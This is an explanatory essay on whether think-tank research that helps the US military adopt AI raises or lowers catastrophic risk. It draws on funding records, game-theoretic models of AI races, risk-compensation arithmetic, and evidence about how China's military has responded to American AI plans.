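# Does policy research that helps the US military use AI make AI less safe?

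## What is the question, and whose research is it about?

The US Department of Defense, which many official documents have called the Department of War since September 2025, uses artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, plan logistics, steer drones and support commanders' decisions. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for faster adoption. Companies build most of the systems, while think tanks and university centres provide much of the advice on how to buy, test, use and limit them. Donors who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe provide some of the funding for that advice.

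People who share that fear disagree about whether the advice makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Critics say the advice speeds up a dangerous military competition. Defenders reply that the department will use AI with or without the researchers, and that researchers whom officials trust can make that use safer.

The dispute is about defence AI policy research, meaning studies, briefings and recommendations on how the department should buy, test, use or limit AI. This does not include building the systems. AI safety here means preventing catastrophic harm from AI, whether through loss of human control, accident, misuse or a war that AI helps to cause. Safety is broader than alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives its developers and users intend. Even a perfectly aligned targeting system can help to widen a war. Adoption means putting AI into regular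 military use, which may happen years after its invention or purchase. Assurance means testing, evaluating and certifying a system, before and during use, to show whether it works as intended.

### Four kinds of research

Some of this research is about how the department can adopt AI faster. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has advised the Air Force to embed engineers, empower leaders and retain skilled people, so that it can take charge of AI adoption and gain a military advantage.

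Work on assurance starts from the fact that machine-learning systems can fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on, and such conditions are common in war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has a project on how the department should test and validate AI. According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*, the researchers mainly deal directly with officials, scientists at military laboratories and the defence industry. Other groups have built on CNAS's work. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* draws on a CNAS report about testing to argue for regular benchmarks, which are standard tests that would expose a model's weak points before it is used on a mission.

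Research on restraint covers possible limits on how armed forces use AI, as well as confidence-building measures. These are steps short of a treaty, such as a hotline or a shared rule, that lower the chance of accidental or mistaken conflict. CNAS has published a study of such measures, based on all countries' shared interest in avoiding unintended war.

The remaining category is analysis of rivals, above all of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards that examined how the PLA and China's commercial companies work together. The chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee gave the keynote at a conference based partly on the study, and CSET credits the study with informing congressional oversight of chip exports to China. Reading about these contracts may make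 officials want to hurry, but other analysis of rivals gives them a reason to take more time over testing. For example, CSET's *2024 Annual Report* features a study by Sam Bresnick of the technological obstacles to Chinese military AI.

These categories overlap. A convincing test reassures buyers, so assurance research can also speed adoption. CSET has studied the risks of soldiers trusting machines too little and too much. Fixing the first problem gets more AI into use, while fixing the second may hold it back. Advocacy groups also mix the categories. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Beyond Export Controls* announced a defence and intelligence programme that covers escalation between the United States and China, limits on autonomous weapons, and hiring and purchasing reforms that would help the department adopt AI. An institute's name or mission statement is therefore a poor guide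 to the likely effect of any one study.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it

CSET is the clearest case of donors worried about AI catastrophe creating a defence-oriented institute. Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019, according to the funder's grant page, *Georgetown University*. Two further grants followed in 2021, $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, says the $8 million was particularly for work on security and AI.

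The two 2021 grants total $46.92 million, a little less than the $50 million given in some summaries of the field. CSET announced an increase of $42 million that year, about $3 million more than the August grant listed on Open Philanthropy's page, and put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, also reported $42 million in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*. The three grants on Open Philanthropy's page total $101.92 million, so the sources agree on the total but differ on the last instalment.

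The list of donors has changed since then. In CSET's report for 2024, Open Philanthropy was the only donor in the top band, $10 million or more, while the Musk Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and others were in lower bands. One Hewlett grant, of $275,000 in October 2024, was for work whose subjects include military uses of AI, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. Open Philanthropy is not on CSET's list of donors for 2025. The largest donors that year were Craig Falls and Google.org, which each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and the defence contractor Leidos gave less than $100,000. Open Philanthropy may not have withdrawn, since a funder can pay for several years at once, but a description of CSET's funding written in 2021 is now out of date.

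Open Philanthropy paid for CNAS's project on AI safety and stability, described above, which is one of many programmes at the think tank. RAND is much older and larger, and it runs research centres that the department sponsors. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.5 million in 2025 for work on emerging technology, a small sum compared with its government contracts. The organisations overlap more in people than in budgets. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became RAND's president in 2022. Schmidt set up the Special Competitive Studies Project in 2021 to continue the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he had chaired. The project's stated purpose is to strengthen American competitiveness.

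The complaint that safety donors are paying for military AI advice therefore fits CSET's first years well but applies only slightly to RAND. It hardly applies to the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose founder never presented it as a safety organisation.

### Why donors worried about catastrophe paid for it, and why others objected

Open Philanthropy took its main argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. Danzig argued that national security officials focus too much on technological superiority, which is not the same as security. A better weapon does nothing to prevent accidents or deal with what he called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any one part. His example was the First World War, which he traced to the way states had adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy thought AI's emergent effects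 could include arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, and that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make such risks much worse. It wanted officials to have advisers who understood this. It considered Matheny unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, and officials would listen to him because he had run the US intelligence community's research agency.

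The grant was meant to slow or civilise a competition. Open Philanthropy also had reservations: useful advice might be impossible so early, attention from CSET might bring premature regulation of AI, Matheny might leave, and new organisations tend to run into unforeseen trouble. It did not list the objection that critics now press, that such an institute might help the armed forces adopt AI faster. CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, so it is best read as a statement of what both organisations hoped for in 2019.

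According to Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, an assessment for donors, CSET aims to influence US policy both through research and by training people who go on to jobs where they can influence it themselves. By 2021, former CSET staff had gone on to work at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

Others who feared a catastrophe just as much came to the opposite view. Some of them would prefer the department to be worse at using AI. They look at published reports on gaining a military advantage and see no reason to think the private briefings are more cautious. Defenders can answer that the most valuable warnings are often given in private. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

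MichaelDickens (2025) raises a related objection about language in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*. He is a donor who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone has shown it to be safe, and he thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse. He worries about a lobbying group's warning that an adversary could beat the United States to artificial general intelligence, because the wording seems to encourage an arms race even if its writers do not want one. The group lobbies Congress, so this example is only indirect evidence about advice to the department. The same worry applies to any study that presents AI mainly as a contest with China.

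People in this circle have also debated whether it would be good if influential parts of the US military took the risk from misaligned AI seriously. Those who think it would be good point first to money. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, has a budget in the billions, and even a modest share of it could multiply spending on safety research. They also argue that officers who understood the danger might be more careful about the research they fund. The armed forces have experience keeping secrets, which could help stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and their concern would give the subject legitimacy with the public. The military consists of many partly independent headquarters, and on this view persuading one of the few that matter could be enough.

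The doubters reply that a clumsy presentation could turn the civil service against the subject for years. Even a persuaded agency might run a large, noisy and useless programme, with layers of managers between the researchers and the problem. Another objection draws on Thomas Schelling's work on coercion. Once rivals know that Washington badly wants to prevent something, they can demand concessions for their help. The reply is that it would be an improvement on the present if China traded its cooperation on AI risk for concessions. A few people reject the premise because they fear an AI that faithfully serves an army about as much as one that serves nobody.

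All of this concerns teaching the military about the dangers of AI. A person could consistently favour that and oppose helping the military use AI. The defence of research on faster adoption usually depends on the claim that officials are more likely to listen to warnings from people who have already been useful to them. If officials would listen just as well to outsiders, or if they take the useful advice and ignore the warnings, the research has to be justified by its own effects.

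### What "net harmful" requires

Research is net harmful if it leaves the risk of catastrophe higher than it would have been had the research not been done. Written as a difference:

change in risk = P(catastrophe, with the research) − P(catastrophe, without it)

The research is net harmful when the result is above zero. The second term is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the research, including what others would have done in its place. Nobody can observe it. If CSET had not written a report, another think tank might have written much the same one, or a company with a product to sell might have advised the department. Comparing the risk before and after a report does not isolate the report's effect, because the risk may be rising for other reasons.

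Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI system would enter service at the start of 2030 with a 4% chance of a serious accident each year. A study brings that date forward to the start of 2028 but also leads to better tests that cut the yearly chance to 2%. By the end of 2031, the total chance of an accident is about 8%, whether it comes from four years at 2% or two years at 4%. The study has therefore raised the chance of an accident if we stop counting before then, and lowered it if we count for longer. The example leaves out rival states' responses to the earlier date, which critics expect to cause most of the damage.

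The answer also depends on which risks count. Someone concerned only with losing control of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) will hardly care about software that schedules aircraft repairs, unless it draws the military and the AI companies into a faster race. Someone who also counts accidental war will care a great deal about AI in early-warning or targeting systems, even when the models are modest. Losing influence to China is a separate concern, and matters here only if it changes the chance of a catastrophe.

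The answer also depends on whether one judges a single study, an institute or the whole activity. A single study is easy to replace and rarely changes much, so its effect is usually close to zero, though a well-timed paper on testing may be an exception. An institute also has effects through its reputation and the staff it sends into government, and its work on adoption may make officials more willing to listen to its work on restraint. If all the outside researchers stopped, nobody of the same kind would replace them, and the department would rely more on its own staff and on vendors. The whole activity could therefore do harm even though hardly any study makes a difference alone, for instance if hundreds of papers together persuade officials that the US is in a race. It could also do good overall while including some harmful studies. A donor deciding whether to fund one more project and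 a critic who wants the field to shrink may disagree only because one is judging a single project and the other the whole field.

### The two causal chains

The critics argue that the research leads the department to adopt AI sooner or more widely than it otherwise would. In their account, China and other rivals notice and speed up their own programmes. Under that pressure, the armed forces on each side spend less time on testing and leave more to machines, while governments press their AI companies to hurry. Accidents, escalation or loss of control then become more likely. The critics are right only if each step holds and the research contributes enough to the first step to matter.

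The argument for this research depends on the Defense Department adopting AI at much the same pace whatever think tanks do. Researchers who know the military's problems must then be able to gain its trust and use it to win better tests, limits on use or understandings with rivals. The department must keep to those safeguards even when they become inconvenient. Finally, the safeguards must reduce risk by more than the research adds to it, including the risk that commanders rely on AI more heavily because it has become safer to use.

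## Does military competition make AI less safe, or does a lead allow caution?

The critics' argument starts from the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own security make others less secure, so that they respond in kind. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the idea its best-known form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma can arise even if neither side wants a war. Suppose the US, fearing a surprise attack, fields software that quickly finds mobile missile launchers. Chinese planners cannot tell whether the software is meant for fending off an attack or for starting one, so they build more launchers and put their forces on higher alert. American officers then see a rival that is arming, and their original fear seems justified.

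Jervis thought two conditions made this worse. The first is that attack has the advantage over defence, so whoever waits may lose. The second is that offensive and defensive preparations look alike, so even a peaceful state cannot arm without alarming its neighbours. Competition is most dangerous when both hold. If preparations look alike and defence is easier, states still alarm one another, but they have less reason to race because each can feel safe with a smaller force than its rival has.

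Military AI meets the condition that defensive preparations can look offensive, because software that combines images from satellites and drones can help an army stop an invasion or launch one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong. According to *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on Eric Drexler's blog, precautions that seem reasonable to one side can look like aggression to the other.

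Whether AI favours attack is less clear, and the answer probably differs between systems. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues review fear that AI will find the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear powers rely on to strike back after an attack. Others worry about a missile defence that lets nothing through, because a state protected by it could attack without fearing retaliation. James Fearon, a political scientist, expects countermeasures to defeat both. Specialists in cyberwarfare disagree as well. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, cites one scholar who thinks cyber weapons favour attackers and another who thinks they favour defenders. It also cites a model that reconciles the two views, in which investment helps attackers up to a point and defenders after that.

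The security dilemma also assumes that both governments mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants to seize territory, a weak opponent may tempt it, and arming can prevent a war. Many arguments about AI and the military are therefore partly arguments about what China's government wants, which no study of AI can settle. The historical record does not settle whether arming leads to war, either. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews the statistical work and reports that early studies linked rapid arming to war, while later ones found the link only for some kinds of arms race. One later study found it for most arms races but not for nuclear build-ups or races between bitter rivals, the cases most like the US and China.

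### A model in which safety costs speed

A race can also cause a disaster without a war if the competitors skip precautions. During the Second World War, the US military moved quickly from biplanes to jets, and accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the pressure to skip precautions among teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model could also apply to states.

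Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

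Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The more capable team always wins, but it can't be as careful as it likes, because the other team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The result is:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.0, the laggard's is 0.7 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0 minus 0.5, or 0.5. The laggard could then win by cutting its own safety to 0.19, for a score of 0.51. That would give it a 19% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.7. The laggard could match that score only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it gains nothing by trying. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

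| Leader's lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

Both sides of the dispute can use this formula. If the laggard catches up and a lead of 0.8 shrinks to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 70%, which supports the defenders, provided the US is ahead. Suppose that research for the department widens an American lead from 0.3 to 0.5. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to 50%. If China responds by adding 0.2 to its own capability, the chance returns to 70%, and if it adds 0.3, the chance rises to 80%. Whether the research raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how strongly China responds. It also depends on who is ahead. If the US started 0.3 behind, the same help would narrow the gap to 0.1 and raise the chance of disaster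 to 90%.

Reducing enmity also makes the race safer. In the table, with a lead of 0.3, halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%, as much as doubling the lead would. Lower enmity never increases the danger in the model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Research on confidence-building measures has a similar aim. It can reduce the danger even if the US isn't ahead, and it doesn't give a rival a reason to try to catch up.

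These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a race with one finish line, one winner and a prize so large that nothing else matters. Some people expect the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to be like that, but the assumptions fit poorly with most of what the department buys. For example, being first to schedule aircraft repairs with AI does not give a country a permanent win, and a rival that comes second will still use its own system.

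### Laggards who wait and laggards who gamble

Stafford and colleagues changed the race by letting the competitors wait. Each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and its knowledge may grow over time. In every period, a state can deploy the most capable version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most capable version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state with the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

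In this model, a close race is sometimes safer than an unequal one. A lagging state waits if it is too far behind to have much chance of winning, even by taking risks, or if it could live with losing. In those cases, danger rises as the laggard catches up, as in the earlier model. But when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a reasonable chance of working, the laggard deploys it before understanding it. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. If this laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls.

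Stafford and colleagues compare the competition to a foot race. Runners who are level may not want to risk being caught cheating, and runners who are hopelessly behind give up. Runners slightly behind are the most likely to cut a corner.

A larger American lead could therefore make China reckless or make it give up. Which happens depends on how much China fears losing and whether it can make use of immature systems. A laggard might have a real chance with cheap drones and cyber tools, but not with a technology that needs the best chips and years of testing. The result doesn't show that the US should help China catch up, and the paper warns against reading it so broadly. The paper also suggests that building trust, or persuading both sides not to pursue a technology, may often work better than trying to change the size of the lead.

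### What happens when states learn who is ahead

Some defence AI policy research measures rivals' progress. CSET, for example, has studied Chinese defence contracts and the obstacles facing Chinese military AI. The race models are useful here because they assume that knowing how far rivals have got changes how competitors behave.

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race to build AI can be more dangerous when the teams know how capable they and their rivals are. In one case of their model, two teams each consider losing as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), and their capabilities can differ by up to twice the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions. The chance of disaster is then zero if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, about 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a new reason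 to take risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this result depends on assuming that the team with the higher score always wins. They added a number for decisiveness, which is how much a small performance advantage improves a state's chance of victory. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal, so states have little to gain from cutting corners and the race is usually safer.

Publishing both states' capabilities then makes them compete less if they are far apart in capability, but may lead them to drastically reduce their precautions if they are close. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

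The missile race of the 1950s shows what can go wrong without good information. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, apparently hoping the US would think itself too far behind to compete. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US responded with a rapid build-up, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Sputnik is an example of good information spurring competition. Its launch in October 1957 publicly showed that the two countries were close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that had been running late. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

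An accurate study showing that the PLA is well behind could therefore calm Washington, while one that exaggerates the PLA's capabilities could repeat the missile scare. The effect of an accurate study showing that the two sides are nearly even is harder to judge. It would probably do little harm where AI brings gradual improvements, as in logistics or maintenance, because a small advantage there will not decide a war. It could do more harm if both governments believed that a lead of a few months would be decisive. The model does not include the case of a confidential briefing, where only one side learns anything.

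States act on how decisive they believe AI will be, and they may be mistaken. This gives some theoretical support to some safety donors' worry about race language. A report that describes AI as a contest with a single winner could make officials more willing to take risks, even if every figure in it is correct.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which either state's carelessness can cause a disaster, not just the winner's. Both states then have less reason to be careful, because neither can prevent a disaster alone, even if it is ahead. This kind of race is closer to ordinary military use of AI, where two armed forces deploy their systems at the same time.

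### Can a safer weapon be more dangerous?

Defenders often answer critics by pointing to assurance. Critics reply that armed forces will use a system more if it is safer. This is called risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety improvement has made each one less dangerous.

In its simplest form, the expected number of disasters is:

expected disasters = number of deployments × chance of disaster per deployment

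Suppose an armed force deploys a system 10 times, with a 2% chance of disaster each time, so the expected number of disasters is 0.2. Better testing then cuts the chance to 1%. If the force deploys the system 15 times, the expected number falls to 0.15, so the testing has helped even though use has increased. At 20 deployments the expected number is back to 0.2, and at 25 it rises to 0.25. In general, an improvement that divides the chance of disaster by some number raises the expected number of disasters only if it multiplies use by more than that number.

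However, use may not grow smoothly. A government may refuse to field a system until its danger falls below a certain level, and then field it everywhere. Stafford and colleagues found such a jump in their model. In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If the most capable version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys anything at this stage. Between roughly 17% and 20%, the leader deploys its weaker version, and both states would deploy the most capable one if they drew level. Below 17%, both deploy the most capable version they have at every stage.

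A scientist who reduced the chance from 21% to 19% would therefore increase the overall danger, while reducing the chance to almost nothing would make the overall danger smaller. The exact thresholds depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but for a wide range of other numbers, a small improvement can still do harm where a large one would help.

Enmity between rivals strengthens the defenders' case, because bitter rivals may already be willing to deploy their most dangerous systems. Safety improvements would then encourage fewer new deployments and be more likely to reduce the danger. If the US and China would field an unreliable targeting system anyway, making it more reliable is probably worthwhile. The worry about risk compensation is strongest for systems that both countries have so far held back, such as weapons that choose their own targets without a person's approval. Stafford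 and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a partial improvement until the technology is substantially safer, or work on a less powerful version that states might use instead.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, applied the same reasoning to military power as a whole. The post, *Four practices where EAs ought to course-correct*, claimed that better Western weapons lead to better outcomes for the world. Its author accepted that they might encourage politicians to start bad wars, but expected this to cancel only part of the benefit. A reader replied that it was not at all clear whether a more capable US military was good or bad.

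The author answered with an analogy to seat belts. According to the theory of risk homeostasis, people adjust their behaviour until they face the same risk as before, so drivers with seat belts should speed up enough to cancel the benefit. The author said that drivers did go faster, but not by that much. A stronger state would likewise use some of its strength for bad conquests and some for winning justified wars, saving money or keeping its politics stable. The reader found this reasonable but said that a claim about something as complicated as international politics needed far more evidence.

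The analogy is a good reply to the assumption that risk compensation always cancels a safety gain, but it is a weaker defense of military power, because a seat belt doesn't make other drivers feel threatened and buy heavier cars. The author saw this difficulty and suggested that, in a pure security dilemma, better weapons would have no net effect on security. That understates the harm, because both states would also have spent money and perhaps fielded systems they did not understand. The author then argued that the real effect would be positive because some American aims also benefit other countries. A reader who doubts those aims has no reason to accept this conclusion.

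### The case for an American lead

People who want the US to stay ahead mainly argue that a country with a lead can stop and test its AI without falling behind, that it can deter attack if it is strong, and that it has something to offer in negotiations.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, combined them in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by limiting rivals' access to advanced chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined. In early 2025 he added that even a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help make better AI systems.

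The argument that a lead allows caution depends on the leader using its advantage for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader always does, because it wins whatever happens and can only gain from being more careful. Real governments can use a lead for other things. The US learned in 1961 that it was far ahead in missiles, but it kept building them and had more than 1,000 by 1965, though deterrence may have required some of them.

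In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that American politicians and companies now treat safety rules as an obstacle to winning. He cites Vice President Vance's 2025 warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. If officials think that way, a larger lead will not make them more careful. But their speeches are only indirect evidence of how the armed forces test their systems. The argument that a lead allows caution is stronger where a law or contract requires the Defense Department to use some of its time for testing.

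Abiri also doubts that leads last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figures come from an index published in 2025, so they are too old to show the present gap. They also measure the performance of AI models, which can differ from what armed forces can do with them. Abiri argues more generally that software spreads quickly. If so, the US may permanently give up safeguards for an advantage that lasts a few months. Amodei's argument, by contrast, depends on AI speeding up its own development enough for the leader to pull away before others can copy it.

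Deterrence works if a rival believes that starting a war would leave it worse off. AI that helps commanders survive a first strike or spot an invasion early could strengthen that belief. But a lead becomes dangerous when it seems about to remove the rival's own ability to deter. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war. A government that expects to be helpless in two years has a reason to act now, and may do so even if its fears are wrong.

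Several papers make this objection. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race is attractive if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but that the same belief makes the race dangerous, because a rival who shares it has a strong reason to prevent an American victory. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that any state's bid for sole control of such AI would provoke rivals to disable the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and hope it would deter such bids. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers, so racing would bring extra danger for a smaller benefit than its supporters expect.

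These objections depend on how large and how visible the lead is. A rival is unlikely to risk a war to stop a slightly better targeting aid, but it might if it expected to lose its nuclear deterrent. The lead that advocates want is therefore difficult to achieve, because it has to be large enough to give the US time but not so large that China feels it must act. There is more room for a safe lead if Fearon is right that countermeasures will protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and if China believes this too.

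The argument that a lead gives bargaining power has the most encouraging theory behind it. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on races between states, takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power while checking that they do not build weapons. In its model, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is large, this works only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow, because a laggard that is almost level may prefer to race and one that is far behind has little to offer. So a lead can help to secure an agreement, but only if the leader is willing to give some of it away, which may be hard for a government that sees its lead as the main protection against China.

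### A lead in frontier AI and a lead in military adoption

Most of these arguments concern frontier AI, but policy research for the department mostly affects adoption. American companies could have the best models in the world while the US military was slow to use them, and a country with weaker models could put them into thousands of drones.

The distinction matters most for the argument about caution. A company with a year's lead can spend six months on testing and still be ahead. For an armed force that leads in adoption, more testing usually means fielding later, which reduces its lead. The model by Stafford and colleagues separates what a state knows from what it deploys. For a state that has not yet mastered the technology, the chance of disaster falls as the gap between its knowledge and its deployment grows. Research that leads the department to deploy more without improving its understanding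 narrows that gap. Assurance research can widen it by improving the department's understanding, as long as the department does not respond by fielding something more ambitious.

A lead in adoption can still deter an attack, and experience with simple systems may teach officers where AI fails. But it gives little support to the claim that being ahead allows more time for caution. Anyone making that claim must show that military adoption helps American companies keep their lead in frontier AI, for example through government contracts, and that the companies use the extra time for safety. Critics who blame the department for a race to superintelligence must likewise show that military adoption drives frontier development, because using AI to speed up logistics does not by itself lead anyone to train a larger model. Policymakers can also treat the two leads differently. Hendrycks, Schmidt and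 Wang warn against a bid for sole control of superintelligence, yet advise the US to bring AI into its armed forces.

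## Do rival states respond to what the US military does with AI?

The critics' argument depends most on how China reacts. If China would adopt military AI at the same speed whatever the US did, research that speeds up American adoption might still cause accidents, but it would not contribute to a race. Critics therefore need evidence that American adoption leads a rival to adopt AI faster or less carefully.

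A rival could react to systems the US has put into use, to official strategies and speeches, or to published think-tank work. The distinction matters because researchers directly control only what they publish.

### What Chinese military writers made of American plans

In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, announced the Third Offset Strategy. Many Chinese strategists understood it as a plan to use AI to preserve America's military advantage. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, traces how they responded in print. It covers 140 articles from China's largest academic database that were published between 1988 and 2022 and have the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers worked for Chinese military institutes, universities and companies. Ninety of the articles (64%) mention the US, which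 comes up more often than all other countries combined.

Few people wrote about the subject before 2015, but interest then grew quickly. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, argued in 2017 that the US had released its strategy to widen its lead over potential opponents, and that China urgently needed to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA National Defence University, thought falling behind in AI might be worse than falling behind in earlier technologies. An army can catch up in machinery by buying newer equipment, and in computer networks by building them up over time, but he thought an army that fell behind in AI might never recover, because a war might not leave it time.

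Specialists on the PLA also think the American strategy influenced China. According to a paper from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, China's reaction to the strategy has shaped which military innovations the PLA prioritises. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("Digitisation"), an early article on the PLA and AI, traces the PLA's first ideas on the subject partly to its close study of the Third Offset. It adds that Chinese thinking could later diverge from American thinking because the PLA has its own strategic culture.

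But at about the same time, in early 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Hu co-wrote the most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles, which is about AlphaGo and its possible military uses. The Pentagon had nothing to do with AlphaGo, so the win would have shocked China's defence community whatever the department did. China's national AI plan of July 2017 is also hard to attribute to the Pentagon. Some analysts think it closely resembles American plans published the year before, but those came from the White House and were not mainly about the armed forces.

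The articles are also a selective sample. People who write about "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA's term for warfare that relies on AI, tend to believe in it, and anyone who wants a bigger budget has reason to cite a foreign threat. Wang's employer, for example, sells defence electronics. Chinese writers on submarines or fighter jets may mention the US just as often, but the study has no such comparison. The articles also don't give the PLA's official position. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* explains that the PLA has released no official guidance on intelligentized warfare, so outsiders have to infer its thinking from journals and commentary.

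### What the PLA is trying to buy

Purchasing documents are better evidence than articles because they show what an army wants enough to pay for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses a collection of more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It focuses on requests for finding targets, gathering intelligence, communicating and supporting commanders' decisions.

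They found that the PLA emphasized countering American strengths. It asked for software that could detect submarines from underwater sound, help torpedoes home in on targets, and track ships by combining data from many sensors. It also wanted ways to track satellites. American submarines are usually harder to detect than Chinese ones and could be important in a war over Taiwan, so the PLA has good reason to want help finding them.

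An earlier CSET study of PLA purchasing came to similar conclusions. The PLA regarded the US as a "strong enemy" but also as a role model for developing AI. It was working on undersea drones and surveillance, and on radar that could jam or blind American sensors.

These purchases are clearly a response to American military power, but not necessarily to American military AI. The US Navy had quiet submarines long before the Third Offset. China would want AI to find them even if the American fleet used no AI, so a think tank that persuaded the navy to adopt AI more slowly would not change that interest.

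One finding from the earlier study is closer to what critics fear. The PLA considers its networks vulnerable, and CSET thought it might therefore put AI directly on vehicles and weapons so that they could operate partly or wholly on their own. American skill at jamming or hacking could then push China to give machines more control. But CSET offered this as a possibility, and the pressure again comes from American capabilities in general.

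The purchasing documents have other limits. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by purpose, because many were too vague or had several purposes, so they judged the emphasis on American strengths from reading the requests. Many requests were for small, experimental projects, and none was for a major weapons system. The documents don't show which projects worked or whether any soldier now uses the results. They also cover only two years, too short a period to show whether the PLA's requests changed after an American decision.

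### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that the US and China are not in an AI arms race, though officials and journalists often say they are. Scharre is a former soldier who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, and he now helps run CNAS.

Scharre used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more countries increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other, not because of domestic pressures. Military budgets normally grow by 4% or 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year. That was about 0.7% of its budget, far too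 little to count as an arms race.

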